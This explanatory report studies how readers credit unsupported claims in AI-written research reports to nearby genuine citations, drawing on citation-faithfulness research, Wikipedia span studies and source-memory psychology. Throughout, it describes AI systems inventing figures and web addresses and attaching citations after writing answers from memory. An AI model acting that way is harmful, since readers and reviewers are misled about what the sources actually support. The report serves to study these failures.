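# How readers credit unsupported claims to nearby genuine sources in AI-generated reports

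## What a citation covers and how it can fail

AI systems now write long research reports with citations. The most elaborate, called deep research systems, search many web pages, take notes, and assemble a report with links or numbered markers that point back to the pages. These let readers check the text against its sources. But a paragraph with a single marker can mix sentences that the source supports with sentences that it doesn't, and a reader may credit all of them to the source.

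Here is an invented paragraph of that kind, about a town that does not exist:

> Marrowby opened a protected cycle lane on Mill Road in March 2024. Over the next twelve months the average number of cyclists on the road rose from 410 to 560 a day. Injuries to cyclists on the road fell by 38% over the same period. The lane has persuaded many residents to give up driving to work. *Source: Marrowby Council, Mill Road Cycle Lane: First-Year Review, 2025.*

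Suppose the council's review in the Marrowby example is genuine and the link to it works. The review gives the opening date and both cyclist counts, but it doesn't mention injuries, which actually fell by 9%. The system made up the 38% figure. The example's last sentence is an inference from the counts. Nobody asked the new cyclists how they used to travel, so the inference may or may not be true. The example's last two sentences are both *unsupported claims*, a term that applies whether or not a claim is true.

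The *citation span* is the text that a citation supports. Here it is the first two sentences, although the marker comes after the fourth. A reader makes a *scope error* if, while looking at the paragraph, they take the citation to cover words it does not support, and so think the council reported the 38% fall in injuries. A *source misattribution* is a mistake of memory, as when a town planner recalls the 38% figure a month later and is sure it came from the council's review. A scope error can lead to a source misattribution, but a reader who saw at the time that the figure had no source can also later misremember it as coming from the review.

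### Four failures

An AI system can cite a work that does not exist. If the council had never published a review, anyone who looked for it would have found that out. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls such fabricated sources relatively easy to spot. They are still common enough to matter. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with access to real search results fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they gave. Some fabricated sources are also well disguised. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of 100 fabricated citations in papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes false references with working links to other, real papers. A reviewer (anyone who must judge a report before others rely on it) may click the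 link, see a real paper, and stop checking.

A source can also exist but not support the claim, which someone can only detect by reading the source and comparing the two. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) sorts citation failures in student dissertations into three levels and ranks this one as the hardest to detect. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) divides such failures into nine categories, which range from factual slips to errors that only a close reading of the source exposes, and include over-generalization and over-specificity. For example, a report would over-generalize if it turned the count on Mill Road into a rise in cycling across Marrowby, and it would be too specific if it changed "more cyclists" to "more commuters".

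A claim with no citation can also sit beside a claim that has one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, collected examples from AI answers to clinical questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a blood-pressure target with a citation, then added an uncited sentence on how strong the recommendation was and what evidence supported it. GPT-4.1 mini wrote a paragraph of advice on diet, statins and cholesterol targets and put all five citations at the end.

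An uncited sentence may still have support in a source. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three deep research systems, in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. They distinguished hallucinations, which were unsupported by anything the agent had read, from "uncited output", where the agent had read supporting material that carried a citation but left the citation out. They needed the systems' internal logs to tell the two apart, because both look the same in the finished report.

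Whether a sentence misrepresents its source or merely lacks one also depends on how many sentences the citation is meant to cover. If the marker in the Marrowby paragraph covers all four sentences, the injury figure misrepresents a real review, but if it covers only the last, the figure is uncited.

### Sources attached after the answer

In the remaining failure, the claim is true and the cited source supports it, but the system did not get the claim from that source. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization* and illustrate it with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model that learned the answer in training can write "Berlin" from memory, then look through search results for a document that agrees and cite it. The output can be identical to that of a model that read the document first. Some systems work this way by design, writing the whole answer before they look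 for evidence.

*Citation faithfulness* is the property that such a citation lacks. In the definition of Wallat and colleagues, a citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- the cited document is among those the system retrieved;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Citation correctness requires only the second condition, and it is what most evaluations test. Comparing the report with its sources cannot establish the third. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues for examining which components inside the model drive the citation instead. Other researchers have altered the sources and observed what changed.

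Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a 2024 model built to give cited answers, and pasted them into documents the model had retrieved but not cited. They then ran the questions again. When the same statement reappeared, the model cited the doctored document 57% of the time. This figure is often quoted, but it comes from one model, and a later test found much lower rates. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar procedure on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored every answer, and controlled for what the model would have cited anyway. Citations moved to the doctored passage for 2.9% to 14.8% of claims, depending on the set of questions. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted four words of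 that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

A citation that moves like this is following matching words, but that doesn't prove the answer came from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this more directly by changing a fact, usually a date, everywhere it occurred in the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that still gave the original value could not have taken it from the passages. Across six models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify. The rate depends on how implausible the planted value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory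 still carried a citation. Automatic checks of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying those answers.

All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. But with any model, a post-rationalized citation to a document that agrees will pass any test of support. It is less clear how much this should worry a reader. Someone who opens the source and finds the claim there has checked the claim, whatever order the system worked in. The problem is with sentences nobody checks, because if a system picks citations to fit what it has already written, a citation is no sign that it wrote the sentence from the source.

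### Recall and precision

Two measures run through nearly all research on AI citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, gave them the form that later work mostly follows. *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing support that their citations fully support. Liu and colleagues count almost every statement about the outside world as needing support, however obvious it seems, and treat one sentence as one statement. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to:

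citation precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations in the response, and F is the number that fully support their statement. P is the number of citations that support only part of their statement, counted only when no single citation supports the whole statement but all of them together do. If one source links cycling to a healthier heart and another links it to lower cholesterol, and a sentence claims both benefits and cites both sources, both citations count toward P. There is a trade-off between recall and precision. A report that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

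Both measures depend on knowing which citations belong to which sentence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is often ambiguous, because a marker after two statements might support both or only the second. They counted a citation only toward the sentence that contains it. In the Marrowby paragraph, the first three sentences have no citation and the fourth has one that does not support it, so under this rule recall is zero out of four and precision is zero out of one. If the marker instead applied to all four sentences and counted once for each, the same text and source would score two out of four on both measures.

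Later evaluations have chosen other rules, and the choice matters most for reports that don't cite claim by claim. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of AI-written research summaries, counts a sentence as covered if the sources cited in that sentence, or within a set number of sentences before or after it, fully support it. Zhang and colleagues varied how many preceding claims a citation could cover, but never let it extend past the previous citation. When a citation could cover only the nearest claim, 49.6% of GPT-4.1 mini's claims had one. When it could cover up to five, 86.3% did. GPT-5 mini cited claim by claim, so its figure was 100% in both cases.

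### How far citations reach in practice

None of these rules was a finding about where spans really end. For that, somebody has to read the sources. Fetahu, Markert and Anand (2017), in *Fine-Grained Citation Span Detection for References in Wikipedia*, did so for a sample of Wikipedia articles as they stood in November 2016. They cut each paragraph into fragments, splitting sentences at commas, colons, semicolons and the like, and defined the span of a citation *c* in a paragraph *p* as

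φ(*p*, *c*) → *S*′ ⊆ *S*, such that *c* ⊢ δ for every fragment δ in *S*′

*S* is the full sequence of fragments in the paragraph, *S*′ is the part that makes up the span, and *c* ⊢ δ means that the cited source covers fragment δ, explicitly or by implication. The definition does not include the position of the citation marker.

The sample held 509 pairings of a paragraph with one of its citations to a news story or web page, drawn from 134 articles. The paragraphs were long, with around eight sentences and 23 fragments each. On average, a citation to a news story covered 28% of the fragments, and a citation to another web page covered 30%. Other sources may have covered the remaining 70% or so, since the paragraphs averaged 4.4 citations each. But a reader who assumed that any one citation supported the whole paragraph would, on average, have been wrong about most of the text.

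Most citations covered one sentence or less. Of the 509, about 63% covered more than half a sentence and no more than one, and another 48 covered half a sentence or less. The other 140 covered more than one sentence, including 12 that covered more than five. Among citations that covered between two and five sentences, 18% of those to news stories and 21% of those to web pages skipped at least one sentence, leaving text the source did not cover between sentences that it did. In 3.7% of cases, the span continued past the citation marker.

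Fetahu and colleagues also tried out the simple rules that a reader or a program might use to guess a span.

| Rule: the citation covers… | Share of chosen text that the source covers | Share of covered text that the rule finds | First measure, for spans of half a sentence or less | Second measure, for spans over two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sentence with the marker | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
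| that sentence, plus up to two on either side if they contain cue words such as "this" | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| everything back to the previous citation | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

Assuming that a citation covers only the sentence containing its marker works well on average, because most citations cover about one sentence. But when the source covered half a sentence or less, most of the text this rule selected was not covered by the source, and when the source covered more than two sentences, the rule missed two-thirds of the covered text. Selecting everything back to the previous citation captures far more of the longer passages, but more than half of the words it selects are not covered by the source. No adjustment removes this trade-off, because two paragraphs can look alike, with markers in the same place, while their sources cover different amounts of text. A rule that selects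 continuous text also cannot leave out a sentence in the middle.

The classifier that Fetahu and colleagues trained, which used both the wording of the source and the layout of the paragraph, did not solve the problem either. It did better than the simple rules on very short spans, but over the whole sample it scored below the one-sentence rule on a measure that combines the two shares. Language models have improved greatly since 2017 and would surely do better now, but only by comparing each fragment with the source, as the definition requires.

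People can reliably identify the text a citation covers. One author labelled the whole sample, a second annotator labelled a tenth of it, and their agreement was high (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The work was slow, taking up to 2.4 minutes on average for a single citation in a single paragraph. The sample came from human-written encyclopedia entries, and the annotators left out citations that were plainly unsuitable for the paragraph, so citation spans in AI reports may be distributed quite differently.

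### Text–source integrity

Wikipedia's editors faced the same problem long before AI reports did, because many people rewrite each article. They call their principle *text–source integrity*, meaning that readers should be able to see which part of the text a citation supports. In the 2024 wording of their guideline on citing sources, they warn against adding material to a sentence or paragraph that already has a footnote if the source does not support the addition. They call it "highly misleading" to place material so that the source appears to support it. An editor who adds a fact should add a source for it, or combine several sources in one footnote that states which source supports which point.

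Marrowby's third sentence is the addition the guideline forbids. Moving the marker to the end of the second sentence, where the support stops, would fix this and leave the other two visibly without a source.

However, the guideline deliberately allows a single citation after the last of several consecutive sentences if one source supports them all; repeating it after each would be "overkill". So a paragraph that follows the rule, with four supported sentences and one marker at the end, looks just like Marrowby's. Readers who have learned the convention have a good reason to apply the citation to the earlier sentences too, but this misleads them when the source supports only some of those sentences.

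Wikipedia's essay on why most sentences should be cited shows what can go wrong when one citation covers several sentences. Its example is three sentences about the sun and the moon with a single citation at the end. If a second editor inserts an unsourced sentence about their colours, readers can't tell which sentence was added. If the second editor instead gives the middle sentence its own source, the first sentence also seems to rest on that source, which does not support it. The essay also describes a real case. Its author had cited every sentence of a passage on the Polish general Tadeusz Kościuszko. Someone removed the repeated citations, the paragraph was later split in two, and a reviewer complained that half of it had no source. Putting the citations back took ten minutes. The author twice proposed requiring a citation for every sentence except obvious ones, and the community rejected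 the proposal both times.

Even with a citation on every sentence, readers can credit a source with too much, because nearly a tenth of the citations that Fetahu and colleagues examined covered half a sentence or less. Placement also cannot make a source support a claim. Wikipedia's "Directly supports" page treats a citation's location as completely irrelevant to direct support, which depends only on whether the source contains the material.

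Wikipedia also has an edit history, so an editor who doubts a sentence can find out who added it, when, and whether the citation was added at the same time. This is tedious, and the essay's author thinks no reader should have to do it. The closest equivalent for an AI report is the kind of internal log Hirsch and colleagues used, which they had because they ran three open-source systems themselves. A reader who receives only the finished report has only the text, the citation markers and the sources.

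## Theory of how memory assigns a statement to a source

A month later, the town planner recalls the 38% fall in injuries without the report in front of them and credits the figure to the council's review. Two bodies of psychological theory help to explain why. One concerns how people work out where a memory came from, and the other concerns how readers of several texts keep track of who said what. Both long predate AI-written reports, and both explain what readers believe afterwards better than what they do while reading.

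### The source monitoring framework

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out what is now known as the source monitoring framework. In this account, people infer the source of a memory each time from whatever the memory contains, since memories carry no label that gives their source. The mental processes they use to do this are called *source monitoring*.

The inference starts with the details that come to mind. In an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*, Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell describe an event as having many features, such as objects, places, people, colours, emotions and the thoughts someone had at the time. A person stores only some of these features and later recalls only some of what was stored. The person then compares the recalled features with what memories from each possible source are usually like. In an example from *Monitoring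 what is real*, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that they heard it on the radio.

When such details are missing, people rely on general knowledge and on what seems plausible. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, give the example of a person who decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. The person can decide this without remembering anything about reading it.

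People make most of these judgments quickly and with little thought, but they can also check them deliberately. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. People are more likely to check when a mistake would be costly, so the planner might do it before giving evidence at a public inquiry but not over lunch. Even then, checking only helps if there is something else to recall.

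The same process produces both right and wrong attributions. Memories from different sources overlap in their features (some dreams are more vivid than some waking events), so a process that usually works will sometimes fail. The planner's mistake could easily be of this kind. Councils do publish injury figures in reviews of cycle lanes, so crediting this figure to the review is a sensible but wrong guess.

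The framework predicts more errors when the remembered details are a poorer guide to the source. Sources are harder to tell apart when they are similar in meaning or appearance. Showing material from two sources together should also make them harder to tell apart, because the time, the place and the look of the page are the same for both. Divided attention during reading weakens the connection between a statement and the details that would identify its source. According to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, poor attention harms memory for the source more than recognition of the item itself, so a distracted reader may remember a figure but forget where it came from. Distraction or time pressure when the reader later judges the source also increases errors.

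A paragraph like Marrowby's meets most of these conditions. One system wrote all four sentences in the same style and on the same topic, and a reader reads them in seconds.

It also presents a difficulty that the radio example does not. A person deciding whether something came from radio or television has heard or watched it, but the planner never saw the council's review. Everything they remember of the paragraph came from the AI report, and they may know that, but they still need to recall which statements the report credited to the review. Because they have no memory of the review itself, they can rely only on their memory of a small citation marker and their sense of what a council would publish.

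### Recognising, remembering and guessing

Someone who names the right source may have remembered it or guessed correctly. *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring* (Batchelder and Riefer, 1990) introduced a family of mathematical models that separate memory from guessing. A multinomial model uses the branches of a tree to represent the mental steps that could lead to each answer. Researchers estimate the probability of each branch from how often people give each answer.

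Suppose a reader takes a memory test on a report with one genuine source. The test includes a statement that appeared in the report without any source. The reader can answer that the statement was not in the report, that it was there with no source, or that it came from the genuine source. Five probabilities determine the answer:

- *D* is the chance of recognising that the statement was in the report. This is *item memory*.
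- *d* is the chance of remembering, for a recognised statement, that it had no source. This is *source memory*.
- *b* is the chance of guessing that an unrecognised statement was in the report.
- *a* is the chance of guessing the genuine source for a recognised statement, when source memory fails.
- *g* is the chance of guessing the genuine source for an unrecognised statement that the reader guesses was in the report.

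A reader can credit the statement to the genuine source in two ways. They may recognise it (*D*), fail to remember that it had no source (1 − *d*), and guess the genuine one (*a*). Or they may fail to recognise it (1 − *D*), guess that it was in the report anyway (*b*), and guess the genuine source (*g*). Multiplying along each path and adding the results gives

P(credited to the genuine source) = *D*(1 − *d*)*a* + (1 − *D*)*bg*

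The table works through every path with invented values: *D* = 0.8, *d* = 0.4, *b* = 0.2, and *a* = *g* = 0.75.

| What happens | Probability | Value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises it, remembers it had no source | *Dd* | 0.32 | no source |
| Recognises it, forgets, guesses the genuine source | *D*(1 − *d*)*a* | 0.36 | genuine source |
| Recognises it, forgets, guesses it had none | *D*(1 − *d*)(1 − *a*) | 0.12 | no source |
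| Doesn't recognise it, guesses it was there and had the genuine source | (1 − *D*)*bg* | 0.03 | genuine source |
| Doesn't recognise it, guesses it was there with no source | (1 − *D*)*b*(1 − *g*) | 0.01 | no source |
| Doesn't recognise it, guesses it was not there | (1 − *D*)(1 − *b*) | 0.16 | not in the report |

The reader credits the unsourced statement to the genuine source with probability 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39. If *a* and *g* are 0.5 instead, the probability is 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26, so the reader makes a third fewer errors without remembering any more.

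*Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* describes two influences on how people guess. One is general knowledge, as with the left-wing newspaper. The other is probability matching, in which people who have forgotten a source guess in proportion to how often they met each source. If three quarters of the statements in a report have a genuine source, a reader who guesses this way will have a 0.75 chance of guessing that a statement had some source (*a* = 0.75). If the report has twenty sources, the reader would still have to pick one.

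Under probability matching, a reader is more likely to credit an unsourced statement to a genuine source when more of the report's statements are sourced. If 95% of the statements are sourced, and the other values stay the same, that probability is 0.49. The total number of errors still falls, from about ten per hundred statements in the report to between two and three, because there are fewer unsourced statements.

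Better memory for the content makes error more likely. Raising *D* from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the chance of error from 0.39 to 0.42, because people rarely misattribute a statement they have forgotten. A striking figure is therefore more likely to be misattributed than a dull one, unless its lack of a source is also striking.

The invented values for *D* and *d* are plausible. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar model to people's memory of text they had written a week earlier, partly with a chatbot. Participants recognised their material with probability 0.86. When they did, they had a 0.39 probability of remembering whether an idea had come from themselves or from working with the AI, and a 0.62 probability of remembering whether they had written the sentence alone or with the AI. However, the study tested memory of their own part in the work, not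 of cited sources.

For a statement with no source, *d* = 0.4 may be too high, because the absence of a label gives people little to remember. Bell and colleagues showed people product claims labelled as coming from an advertiser or a testing institute, or not labelled at all. They tested memory after a short distracting task and, for the unlabelled claims, estimated *d* at 0.04 for credible ones and 0.00 for the others. With *d* = 0, the chance of error in the worked example rises from 0.39 to 0.63. A real reader would probably do better, since the claims were about dozens of made-up brands, which is harder material than most reports contain.

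Researchers estimate these probabilities by fitting the model to people's answers. The two-source version has eight unknowns but only six independent quantities to fit, so they have to assume that some of the unknowns are equal. They commonly set *a* = *g*, and Bell and colleagues found that their data were compatible with this. The estimates are also averages. Zindulka and colleagues' model reproduced the average responses fairly well but didn't capture some of the dependence between individual answers, which they attributed to some texts' origins being easier to recognize than others'.

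A more basic objection is that the model treats memory as all or nothing, since a reader either remembers the source or guesses. The psychologist Kinchla criticised this assumption and preferred signal detection theory, in which evidence from memory comes in degrees and people set a cut-off for how much they need. The model's creators defended it in *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*, partly by arguing that judging sources is more complicated than the yes-or-no recognition tests that Kinchla's case drew on. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* later compared the two approaches in five experiments and found the multinomial model at least as valid a measuring tool as the signal detection model. That is enough for this report, which uses the multinomial model to separate forgetting from guessing.

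### The documents model and the mush model

The multinomial model starts from a finished memory, and the theory of how people read several texts on one subject describes how readers build that memory. *Building mental models from multiple texts*, by Saux, Britt and colleagues, explains the theory with the example of a forest fire. A newspaper blames the fire on human exploitation of the forest, while a government statement attributes it to normal natural processes. Readers can't merge the two accounts into one picture of what happened, but they can keep both if they remember which source gave each one.

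A reader who does this has built a *documents model*, a mental representation of the texts' content, their sources, and the links between them. The content part combines what the texts describe, including conflicting accounts. The source part has an entry for each document, with details such as its author, date, type and apparent purpose. Some links join a source to its content ("the newspaper blames exploitation"), and others join sources to each other ("the newspaper contradicts the government").

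A reader may understand every sentence of a report and still lose track of who said what. Mahlow, Hahnel and colleagues (2020), in *More Than (Single) Text Comprehension?*, tested 501 German university students and found that understanding several documents was closely related to understanding a single text but separable from it.

*Effects of context and discrepancy when reading multiple documents* (Schoor, Rouet and Britt, 2022) describes two other outcomes. In a *separate representations model*, the reader keeps a separate mental picture of each document and never combines the pictures. In a *mush model*, the reader combines the content but does not represent the sources or connect the content to them. Saux and colleagues put documents models on a continuum from complete separation to complete fusion.

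A planner with a mush model may know a lot about cycling on Mill Road but not which parts came from the council. In the multinomial model, *D* is high and *d* is close to zero. The misattribution happens when a colleague asks where the injury figure came from and the planner, who could admit to not knowing, names the most likely source.

Several factors make readers more likely to form a documents model. The best studied is contradiction. When two sources disagree about a fact, readers look at the sources more and remember better who said what. The reader's purpose also matters. Schoor and colleagues reasoned that students would keep closer track of sources for a professor's seminar than for their own podcast, because students are expected to do so in academic work. Saux and colleagues also list explicit mentions of sources in the text and the position of the source information.

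AI reports offer little of the first, because an unsupported sentence in a fluent paragraph usually agrees with the sentences around it. In the Marrowby paragraph, the claim of fewer injuries fits the account of a successful lane, so nothing prompts the reader to ask who reported what.

An AI-generated report also removes the boundaries between texts. Beker, Jolles and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from texts*, explain that readers find it harder to combine texts they read at different times or in different places, and that even a visible break between two texts may be enough to keep them separate in memory. Each web page has its own title, layout and style, but a deep research system does much of the merging before the reader begins. Mahlow and colleagues cite a study in which readers were more aware of conflicts when the same content was presented as several documents than as one text.

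All this suggests, but does not directly show, that AI reports encourage mush models. Most of the research has used texts that contradict each other, and Saux and colleagues say that more work is needed on how people connect texts that do not. A reader who expects to have to justify every claim may link claims to their sources well, even if the report does nothing to encourage it.

### Errors made with the page open

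A reviewer often has the report on the screen, so they can check the sentence about injuries and the position of the citation marker without relying on memory. Forgetting therefore can't explain a scope error they make while looking at the paragraph, and rereading it may only make them more confident.

The formula leaves out misattributions that begin as scope errors. It assumes that the reader noticed that the statement had no source, so that there was a correct fact to remember or forget. Suppose instead that a share *s* of readers make the scope error while reading, and later remember the source they wrongly assigned with the same probability *d*. Those readers give the wrong answer from memory, without having to guess, and the formula gains a term:

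P(credited to the genuine source) = *D*(1 − *d*)*a* + (1 − *D*)*bg* + *sDd*

With the earlier values and *a* = *g* = 0.75, the chance of misattribution rises from 0.39 to 0.55 if half of the readers make the scope error, and to 0.71 if all of them do. Better source memory makes misattribution more likely among readers who have made the error. If they all had perfect source memory (*d* = 1), their chance of misattribution would rise from 0.71 to 0.83. Taking notes has the same drawback, since a reviewer who writes "38% fall, council review" in the margin preserves the misreading.

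Memory theory still applies to much of what happens around a review. A reviewer on page 30 of a forty-page report may rely on what they remember of page 3. An official may also rely on memory when summarising the report after closing it, or when answering a question about it in a meeting. But if the official writes "the council's review found a 38% fall in injuries" in a briefing, the mistake no longer depends on anyone's memory. The briefing's readers can remember its wording and stated source perfectly and still be wrong about the review.

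Parts of the source monitoring framework may also apply while a reviewer has the report open. The reviewer can judge quickly or check deliberately, and can rely on plausibility to decide what a citation covers, just as people do when deciding where a memory came from. A deliberate check can also include opening the source, which is not part of judging a memory.

The documents model comes closer to explaining scope errors because it describes the mental representation readers build as they read. In this model, a scope error is a link between a source and content that does not belong to it. But in the best-known experiments on contradiction, the text states the link explicitly, as in "The detective claims that the fire in the building was due to sabotage." The model covers whether readers notice and store such links. It has no rule for deciding which of four sentences a citation marker at the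 end of a paragraph applies to.

An account of scope errors would need such a rule, perhaps similar to one of the simple rules that Fetahu and colleagues tested on Wikipedia. Wording probably matters as well as layout. In the Marrowby paragraph, the sentence about injuries ends with "over the same period", which ties it to the cyclist counts that do come from the review.

The account would also have to allow for readers who never consider what a citation marker covers. Someone reading for the gist may see a citation, feel reassured, and form no view about individual sentences until somebody asks. Marking more clearly where a citation's coverage ends would help readers who misjudge the boundary, but it might not help those who aren't looking for one.

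To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to vary the wording and the position of the citation markers, and ask people, with the page open, to mark the words they think each citation covers. Scope errors should appear immediately and change with the layout. Misattributions caused by forgetting should become more common over time, as long as people still remember the statement.

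## Laboratory experiments on misremembered sources

Psychologists have run experiments on memory for sources for decades. In most of them, people read or hear some statements, do something else for a while, and then say where each statement came from. The experimenter knows the right answers, and so can see how often people name the wrong source and which sources they tend to name instead.

### Believable statements and credible sources

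People find a statement more believable when a credible source makes it. In 2004 Alison Fragale and Chip Heath reported three studies showing that people also tend to credit a statement to a credible source when they believe it.

In one study, participants encountered each of several rumours about food either two or five times, according to a book chapter quoted in Nieman Lab's *What makes fake news feel true when it isn’t?* (2020). A typical rumour was that the wax lining of Cup-o-Noodles cups had caused cancer in rats. Participants then learned that some of the statements came from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, and others from the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, and had to say which source each came from. They were more likely to choose *Consumer Reports* for statements they had encountered five times than for those they had encountered twice.

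Participants heard about the two magazines only after they had encountered the statements, so they had no source to remember. In the multinomial model, *d* was zero and every answer was a guess. A planner who never noticed which sentences the council's review supported is in much the same position. Long reports also tend to state their main findings in both the summary and the body, and an unsupported figure benefits from this repetition as much as a sourced one.

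Repetition might have worked without changing participants' beliefs, since a familiar claim could simply seem like something a well-known magazine would print. Another study, which Bell and colleagues summarise, used evidence to change belief. Participants read a newspaper article about a murder and learned that conclusive DNA evidence linked one suspect to it. Afterwards they were more likely to credit a serious newspaper with statements incriminating that suspect than with statements incriminating somebody else.

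The same book chapter describes anecdotal evidence from outside the laboratory. The US Centers for Disease Control and the *Los Angeles Times* tried to debunk a rumour about "flesh-eating bananas", and people came to believe that the *Los Angeles Times* had warned them about the bananas.

### Advertisements among product tests

The food experiment could measure only guessing. Bell and colleagues gave people source labels to remember, then estimated memory and guessing separately.

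In their first experiment, 122 students read 80 claims about products with made-up brand names. Half of the claims carried the label "Advertisement" on a red background, and the other half carried the name of a fictitious independent testing foundation on a blue one. Half of the 80 claims were plausible, such as a claim that some glucose tablets had done well in a comparative test, and half were implausible, such as a claim that only one brand of cornflakes makes breakfast irresistible. The researchers assigned the labels at random within the plausible and implausible sets, so students could not infer the source from plausibility. The students rated each claim's credibility, spent about ten minutes memorising strings of digits, and then took a surprise test on the 80 claims mixed with 80 new ones.

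The students recognised most of the claims (*D* was 0.77 for plausible claims and 0.83 for implausible ones) but had forgotten most of the labels. Estimates of source memory ranged from 0.37 for plausible claims from the foundation to 0.02 for implausible claims from advertisers. When they could not remember a source, the students relied on plausibility and guessed "advertisement" more often for implausible claims. A second experiment, with 111 students and a third of the claims unlabelled, found the same bias.

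The labels affected the students' judgment while they could see them. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated plausible claims from the foundation 0.71 points higher than plausible claims from advertisers. By the time of the test the gap had shrunk to 0.27, and in the second experiment it shrank from 0.49 to 0.09. The students also noticed when a label was missing, since they rated unlabelled claims about as low as advertisers' claims. Ten minutes later they had almost no memory of which claims had been unlabelled.

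The unsupported sentences in an AI report are usually plausible, so readers who guess as these students did would credit them to the more credible source. The students, though, were choosing between a testing foundation and a salesman. Readers of an AI report may never consider the system as a possible source of a claim, and would then choose only among the genuine sources.

In *Coping with high advertising exposure*, Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2022) used moderately plausible claims and varied the share that were advertisements. The table gives the results of three of their four experiments. Under pure probability matching, the last column would equal the share of advertisements.

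| Experiment | Advertising's share of labelled claims | Source memory (*d*) | Chance of guessing "advertising" for a recognised claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources, 93 people | 25% | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| | 75% | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Two sources plus unlabelled claims, 73 people | 25% | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| | 75% | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Two sources, no credibility ratings, 89 people | 25% | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| | 75% | 0.41 | 0.67 |

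People guessed "advertising" more often when they had seen more of it. When advertising made up three quarters of the labelled claims, they guessed it roughly three quarters of the time. When it made up only a quarter, they still guessed it about half the time. Bell and colleagues call this a sceptical guessing bias.

In these experiments, people who had seen three trustworthy claims for every advertisement guessed the trustworthy source only about half the time. Readers who guessed this way would make fewer misattributions than probability matching predicts (0.26 instead of 0.39 in the earlier worked example). Readers of AI reports may be less wary, though, because the participants knew that some claims were advertising and had seen each one labeled, whereas made-up sentences in AI reports are rarely marked.

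People also remembered the labels better when there was more advertising. The researchers interpret this as a defence in which people keep closer track of sources when many are untrustworthy. If that is right, readers of a report that is accurate nearly everywhere have little reason to keep track of its sources.

The remaining experiment, with 179 people, is the most relevant to cited text. Each claim came from one of two institutes with neutral names or had no label. Half of the participants learned that both institutes were respectable, and the others learned that one belonged to a fraudulent advertising agency and published pseudo-scientific rankings. Memory for which institute had made a claim was 0.33 when one institute was a fraud. It was 0.05 when both were respectable, so people in that group could barely tell the two institutes' claims apart ten minutes later.

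Memory for the absence of a label showed the opposite pattern, at 0.03 when one institute was a fraud and 0.26 when both were respectable. This is probably because, with two equally good institutes, the only thing worth knowing about a claim's source was whether it had one. An AI report that cites only reputable sources resembles this condition, so its readers may confuse the sources with one another but still have some idea which statements had none. Putting *d* = 0.26 into the worked example (with *a* = *g* = 0.75 again) gives a 0.47 chance of crediting an unsourced statement to a genuine source, compared with 0.63 if readers remember nothing about missing sources.

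### Details from a later text

Researchers have studied a similar error in eyewitnesses since the 1970s. People see an event, read an account of it that contains false details, and later report some of those details as things they saw. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. One explanation is that the account damages the memory of the event. Another is that people remember the detail from the account but credit it to the event, which would make the error a source misattribution.

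Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson tested the second explanation in 1989. They showed people a picture, then gave them a description that mentioned objects the picture did not contain. Participants who took a yes/no test of what had been in the picture claimed to have seen objects they had only read about. Others had to say whether each object came from the picture, the text, both or neither, and in this group the misinformation effect disappeared.

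The yes/no test lets people answer from familiarity: if an object feels familiar, they say it was in the picture. A question about source reminds them that the object could have come from the text, so they look for details in memory that would show whether they saw it or read about it. Dolgoarshinnaia and Martin-Luengo (2021), in *False Memories in Native and Foreign Languages*, describe this as a stricter criterion, meaning that people demand more of a memory before they accept it. Participants in the yes/no group presumably had the same information in memory but didn't use it.

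Lindsay and Johnson also found the misinformation effect when people read the misleading text before they saw the picture. The text could not have damaged their memory of a picture they had not yet seen, so at least part of the effect must come from confusion about sources.

Asking people about the source of a memory doesn't always prevent these errors. Maria Zaragoza and Sean Lane asked about source directly in experiments published in 1994, and some people still said they had seen details that came only from a later account. Time may also matter, because a question about source can only bring out details that people still remember. Nuest (1993), in *And That's the Way It Was?*, points out that Lindsay and Johnson gave people the misleading text immediately after the picture, while real witnesses may testify years after an event.

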